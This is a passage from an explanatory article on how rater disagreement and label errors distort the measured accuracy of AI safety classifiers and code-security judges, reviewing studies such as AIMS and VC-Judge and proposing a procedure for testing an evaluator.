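The table shows how much this overlap matters when 20% of the reference labels are wrong.

| True accuracy | Score if errors never overlap | Score if errors are independent | Score if errors overlap as much as possible |
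|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 74% | 90% |
| 80% | 60% | 68% | 100% |

The evaluator that scores 100% has learned to miss exactly the same flaws its raters miss. As with reward models, a test on the same raters' labels would rank it above a better evaluator that is right 90% of the time and whose errors are independent of the raters', because the better one scores only 74%. An evaluator's score overstates its true accuracy whenever it repeats more than half of the wrong reference labels.

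### AIMS and its borderline requests

Safety classifiers often screen users' requests before a model answers them. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, tested whether such a classifier improves when trained on new human labels and short descriptions of what the user wants. They started with WildGuardMix, a public collection of labeled requests, and trained three classifiers on a tenth of it. From the rest, they kept requests that the classifiers, on average, rated 35% to 65% likely to be harmful. About 70% of these were adversarial requests, which often hide their purpose behind a story or a role.

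Six university students labelled the requests in AIMS, a dataset of 1,724 annotations of 1,275 requests. For each annotation, a student wrote one sentence about the request's intent and graded the request as completely safe, uncertain safe, uncertain harmful or completely harmful. The median annotation took 57 seconds. The researchers then merged the four grades into safe and harmful.

More than one student labeled 225 of the requests, and kappa for the merged labels was 0.55. If the two labels were about equally common, the students gave opposite labels in roughly 22% of comparisons. Ferrao and colleagues say that most disagreements were between adjacent grades rather than between safe and harmful. But "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful" are adjacent grades, so merging the grades into safe and harmful can turn a mild disagreement into opposite labels. Strictness probably played a part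 as well. A request for an insult for someone with a hairy back is labeled "completely harmful", which many people would dispute.

The students' labels differed from the original ones on 27.5% of requests, with 15.2% changing from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. The students seem to have disagreed with each other almost as often, so the new labels aren't obviously better than the old ones.

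The researchers tested this by training the same classifier on different annotations of the same requests. They gave a large model, GPT-OSS-120B, each request with its label and had it write an explanation supporting that label. They then trained a smaller model, Gemma-3-12B, to produce both the label and the explanation. The scores are average F1 for harmful requests on held-out tests.

| Annotations used in training | Average F1 |
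|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.800 |
| Students' labels | 0.811 |
| Students' labels and intent descriptions | 0.822 |

### How certain is the gain?

Ferrao and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these three scores. For two of their other classifiers, the 95% intervals are about ±0.012. If the intervals here are similar and the scores vary independently, the gain of 0.011 from the new labels is only 1.3 standard errors, and the full gain of 0.022 is about 2.6. The comparisons are probably somewhat more precise than this, because all three classifiers were evaluated on the same tests.

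However, those intervals account only for the choice of test requests, and retraining the same classifier can also change its score. In another experiment, the researchers used one method to train ten classifiers, each on a different sample of preference pairs. The classifiers' F1 scores averaged 0.795, with a standard deviation of 0.010. The researchers reported the classifier that did best on separate validation data, which scored 0.812. This choice raised the reported score 0.017 above the average, more than the gain from the students' labels.

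The 0.822 also came from a search over teachers, students, types of annotation and learning rates. The two comparison runs used the same settings, which the researchers had chosen because they worked well with intent descriptions, so the comparison may have favored the version with descriptions.

The search itself provides some replication. It covered 12 combinations of teacher and student, each tested with no descriptions, model-written descriptions and the students' descriptions. A version with descriptions did best in nine combinations, compared with eight expected by chance, since two of the three versions had descriptions. The version with the students' descriptions did best in six, compared with four expected by chance.

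The best evidence for intent descriptions comes from reinforcement learning, where average F1 rose from 0.818 to 0.836 when the researchers also rewarded a classifier for describing the user's intent as the students had. The 95% intervals overlap only slightly (0.807 to 0.830 and 0.824 to 0.847), although each score again comes from a single training run. The researchers used an automated judge to decide whether the descriptions matched. In a check of 100 descriptions, its decisions about which to reject matched a domain expert's 74% of the time (kappa 0.480), compared with 80% for a second person (kappa 0.597).

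The students' labels may therefore have helped, but the gain is about one point of F1 and could easily disappear if training were repeated a few times. The paper credits "aggregated human annotations", but 1,050 of the 1,275 requests have a label from only one student. Several labels per request might have produced a larger gain.

### VC-Judge and its human reference

*Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (Mou, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduces VC-Judge, an evaluator that decides whether a program has a named weakness. The researchers read a sample of programs and found that about 8.3% had a different weakness from the one named, which VC-Judge would ignore.

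The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 14,952 examples. About 90% came from BigVul, a public collection of vulnerable C and C++ programs with their repairs, and were used to teach the model to detect, name and fix flaws. The rest came from 531 programs in the researchers' own benchmark and 216 model-written programs that three master's students had labeled.

The researchers tested VC-Judge against people they call human experts, mainly three master's students in computer science, whose majority vote became the reference label. The table shows how often each evaluator matched that label. The program counts are inferred from the published percentages.

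| Evaluator | Original tasks (216 programs) | Harder tasks (240) | Repaired programs (240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC-Judge | 78.2% | 74.2% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 76.4% | 72.5% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o | 75.0% | 70.8% | 70.4% |
| CodeQL, a static analyzer | 63.4% | 71.3% | 55.8% |
| CyberSecEval's static analyzer | 58.8% | 73.3% | 57.5% |

VC-Judge has the highest score in every column, but it leads GPT-4-turbo by only four programs on the original tasks and four on the harder ones. The wording of the prompt can change a score by more than that. GPT-4o scored 77.8% on the original tasks, one program short of VC-Judge, when its prompt included worked examples. VC-Judge's score on repaired programs fell from 77.9% to 60.0% when its prompt included them.

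Mou and colleagues don't report how often the three students agreed, so it is hard to know whether the evaluator's 78% is good. If 22% of the reference labels were wrong, a perfect evaluator would also score 78%.

The evaluators also differed greatly in the kind of error they made, which the overall scores don't show. The researchers report how far the share of programs each evaluator rated secure was above or below the students' share, which is enough to estimate both kinds of error. The errors on the 240 programs for harder tasks were as follows.

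| Evaluator | Insecure programs passed | Secure programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VC-Judge | about 38 | about 24 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 33 | 33 |
| CyberSecEval's static analyzer | 63 | 1 |

The static analyzer matched almost as many labels as VC-Judge, but it passed far more insecure programs. GPT-4-turbo found exactly the same share of secure programs as the students, although it disagreed with them about 66 individual programs. (CodeQL's figures for the harder tasks can't be right as published. It matched 71.25% of the labels, but its share of secure programs was 37.28 points higher than the students', which would require at least 37% mismatches.)

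Errors shared by the training and test labels could have raised VC-Judge's score. The paper doesn't say whether the 216 programs in the test on original tasks are the same 216 that students labeled for training. If they are, 78% would be a surprisingly low score on labels the model had already seen. But even if the programs are different, the students' blind spots could affect both sets of labels.

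In another experiment in the paper, the researchers used VC-Judge to select secure programs, trained Llama-2-7B-chat on them, and then scored the trained model's programs with VC-Judge. The share of secure programs rose from 42.6% to 63.0% on the original tasks and from 58.9% to 76.3% on the harder ones, but only from 23.4% to 26.3% on CyberSecEval. The training tasks were similar to those in the paper's own benchmark, which could explain much of the difference. But if VC-Judge misses a certain flaw, programs with that flaw also pass the selection, the model learns to write them, and VC-Judge then scores them as secure.

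### Labeling comments about security

Language models also had trouble labelling comments about code, which seems easier than finding flaws in the code itself. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (Camporese, Massacci and Gong, 2026) used 263 comments in which computer science students explained whether they thought a piece of code was vulnerable. Annotators answered nine yes/no questions about each comment, such as whether it named a variable, mentioned a possible attack or expressed uncertainty.

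Four people had each labeled a quarter of the comments and reviewed another person's quarter. The researchers then gave each model one person's quarter to label. The most detailed prompt included definitions, the other annotators' labels and explanations of confusing cases. The data had not been published, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

| Model | Accuracy | Kappa |
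|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-Max | 86% | 0.61 |

Accuracy is much higher than kappa because the answer to most questions is usually no. DeepSeek and Qwen reached kappas of 0.82 and 0.85 at recognizing comments that reported no vulnerability, but only 0.31 and 0.42 at recognizing those that mentioned a line of code. GPT-5's kappa for recognizing comments that named variables was 0.00, and with one prompt it answered yes for every comment.

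Longer instructions helped only a little. Averaged over the four models, kappa was 0.37 when the prompt only named the questions and 0.42 when it also defined them. Adding the other annotators' labels lowered kappa to 0.35, and explaining the confusing cases brought it back to 0.42.

Camporese and colleagues conclude that the models can't reliably replace a human annotator, and compare them with a human kappa of 0.97. But that kappa measures agreement between an annotator and a reviewer who could see the annotator's labels, and two people working independently would probably agree less. In *SeRe*, six people who independently sorted code-review comments reached 0.88, although they answered only one question about a different set of comments. GPT-5 and Claude clearly fall short of 0.88, while Qwen's result is closer to usable.

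Having to fill in a spreadsheet may also have caused some of the models' errors. The researchers excluded other models that returned the wrong number of rows. The four models date from 2025, so the results may understate what current models can do.

### Why three to five raters may be too few

Most test sets have three to five labels per item. According to *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, this is often too few to show which of two models is better. The usual calculations hide the problem because they treat every label as independent, even though one person labels many items and a strict rater is strict about all of them.

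Labeling more conversations can't remove the error that comes from using few raters. Suppose the share of conversations each rater calls unsafe has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across raters. The average for five raters then has a standard error of at least 15/√5 = 6.7 points, however many conversations they label. With 40 raters, the minimum is 2.4 points.

The researchers measured the effect by using real ratings to simulate two models. One model's answers were another random draw of human ratings. The other's were drawn the same way, but the researchers then changed 30% at random. A good test should show that the altered model is worse.

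With 5,000 ratings from the DICES conversations, the difference in accuracy had a p-value of 0.019 when the researchers drew new raters for each conversation. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the models were equally good.) The p-value rose to 0.045 when they kept each rater's labels together across conversations. With 20% of the answers changed, 25,000 ratings were enough when they drew new raters for each conversation, but 50,000 were still too few when they kept each rater's labels together.

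The results don't support one minimum number of raters for every test. For accuracy on DICES, the successful design with the fewest total labels used 40 raters per conversation. On Toxicity, a collection of social media comments, one label per comment was enough when there were 2,500 comments.

That low number may be misleading. When the researchers reduced DICES to five raters, its results looked much like those for Toxicity, and they suggest that the small number of raters in both sets may be the reason. A simulation can only resample the existing raters, so if those five people happen to be unusually lenient, every simulated panel will be lenient too, and the result will look more certain than it is.

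### A procedure for testing an evaluator

These studies suggest a procedure that a company could use before relying on an evaluator.

1. Draw test items from the answers the evaluator will judge in practice. Have at least four people label each one independently, without seeing the evaluator's verdict. None of them should have labeled its training data. Use many more people for disputed questions of harm.
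2. Record who gave each label. When calculating confidence intervals, resample the raters as well as the items, and keep each rater's labels together.
3. Leave out one rater at a time. Compare that rater and the evaluator with the majority of the others, and report the two figures side by side.
4. Score unanimous and disputed items separately.
5. Count unsafe answers that the evaluator passed separately from safe answers that it flagged.
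6. Ask a specialist who hasn't seen any of the labels to judge a random sample, including items on which the raters and the evaluator agree.

Leaving out one rater makes the comparison between people and the evaluator fair. If each rater is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, two raters match on 68% of items. An equally accurate evaluator would match the majority of three raters on 74%, because the majority is more accurate than any one of them. A company that compared 74% with 68% would wrongly conclude that the evaluator was better than its raters.

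Scoring unanimous and disputed items separately matters because unanimous items are usually easier, as they probably were for the RiskyPy judge. When raters disagree about a flaw, the result of an attack can serve as the reference label. When they disagree about values, the company can check whether the evaluator's confidence falls on items that divide opinion. The judge in *Diverging Preferences* did not show this drop.

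The balance between missed harm and false alarms can change with the test set. When one of the classifiers that Ferrao and colleagues trained on AIMS made an error on an adversarial request, it usually passed a harmful one. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations, 52% of its errors were false alarms. For example, it flagged a user who only asked whether the chatbot was allowed to give instructions about illegal activities. A company that tested the classifier only on adversarial requests would have expected far fewer complaints from ordinary users.

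The specialist's sample can expose errors that the evaluator and the raters share, and it can also correct the overall score. Suppose the evaluator matches the raters' majority on 740 of 1,000 programs. The specialist checks 100 of those and 100 of the other 260, and finds that the evaluator was right about 97 and 69 of them. Its estimated accuracy is then

0.74 × 0.97 + 0.26 × 0.69 = 0.897

or about 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 86% to 93%. This calculation assumes that the specialist makes no mistakes, so it helps to demonstrate an attack wherever possible.
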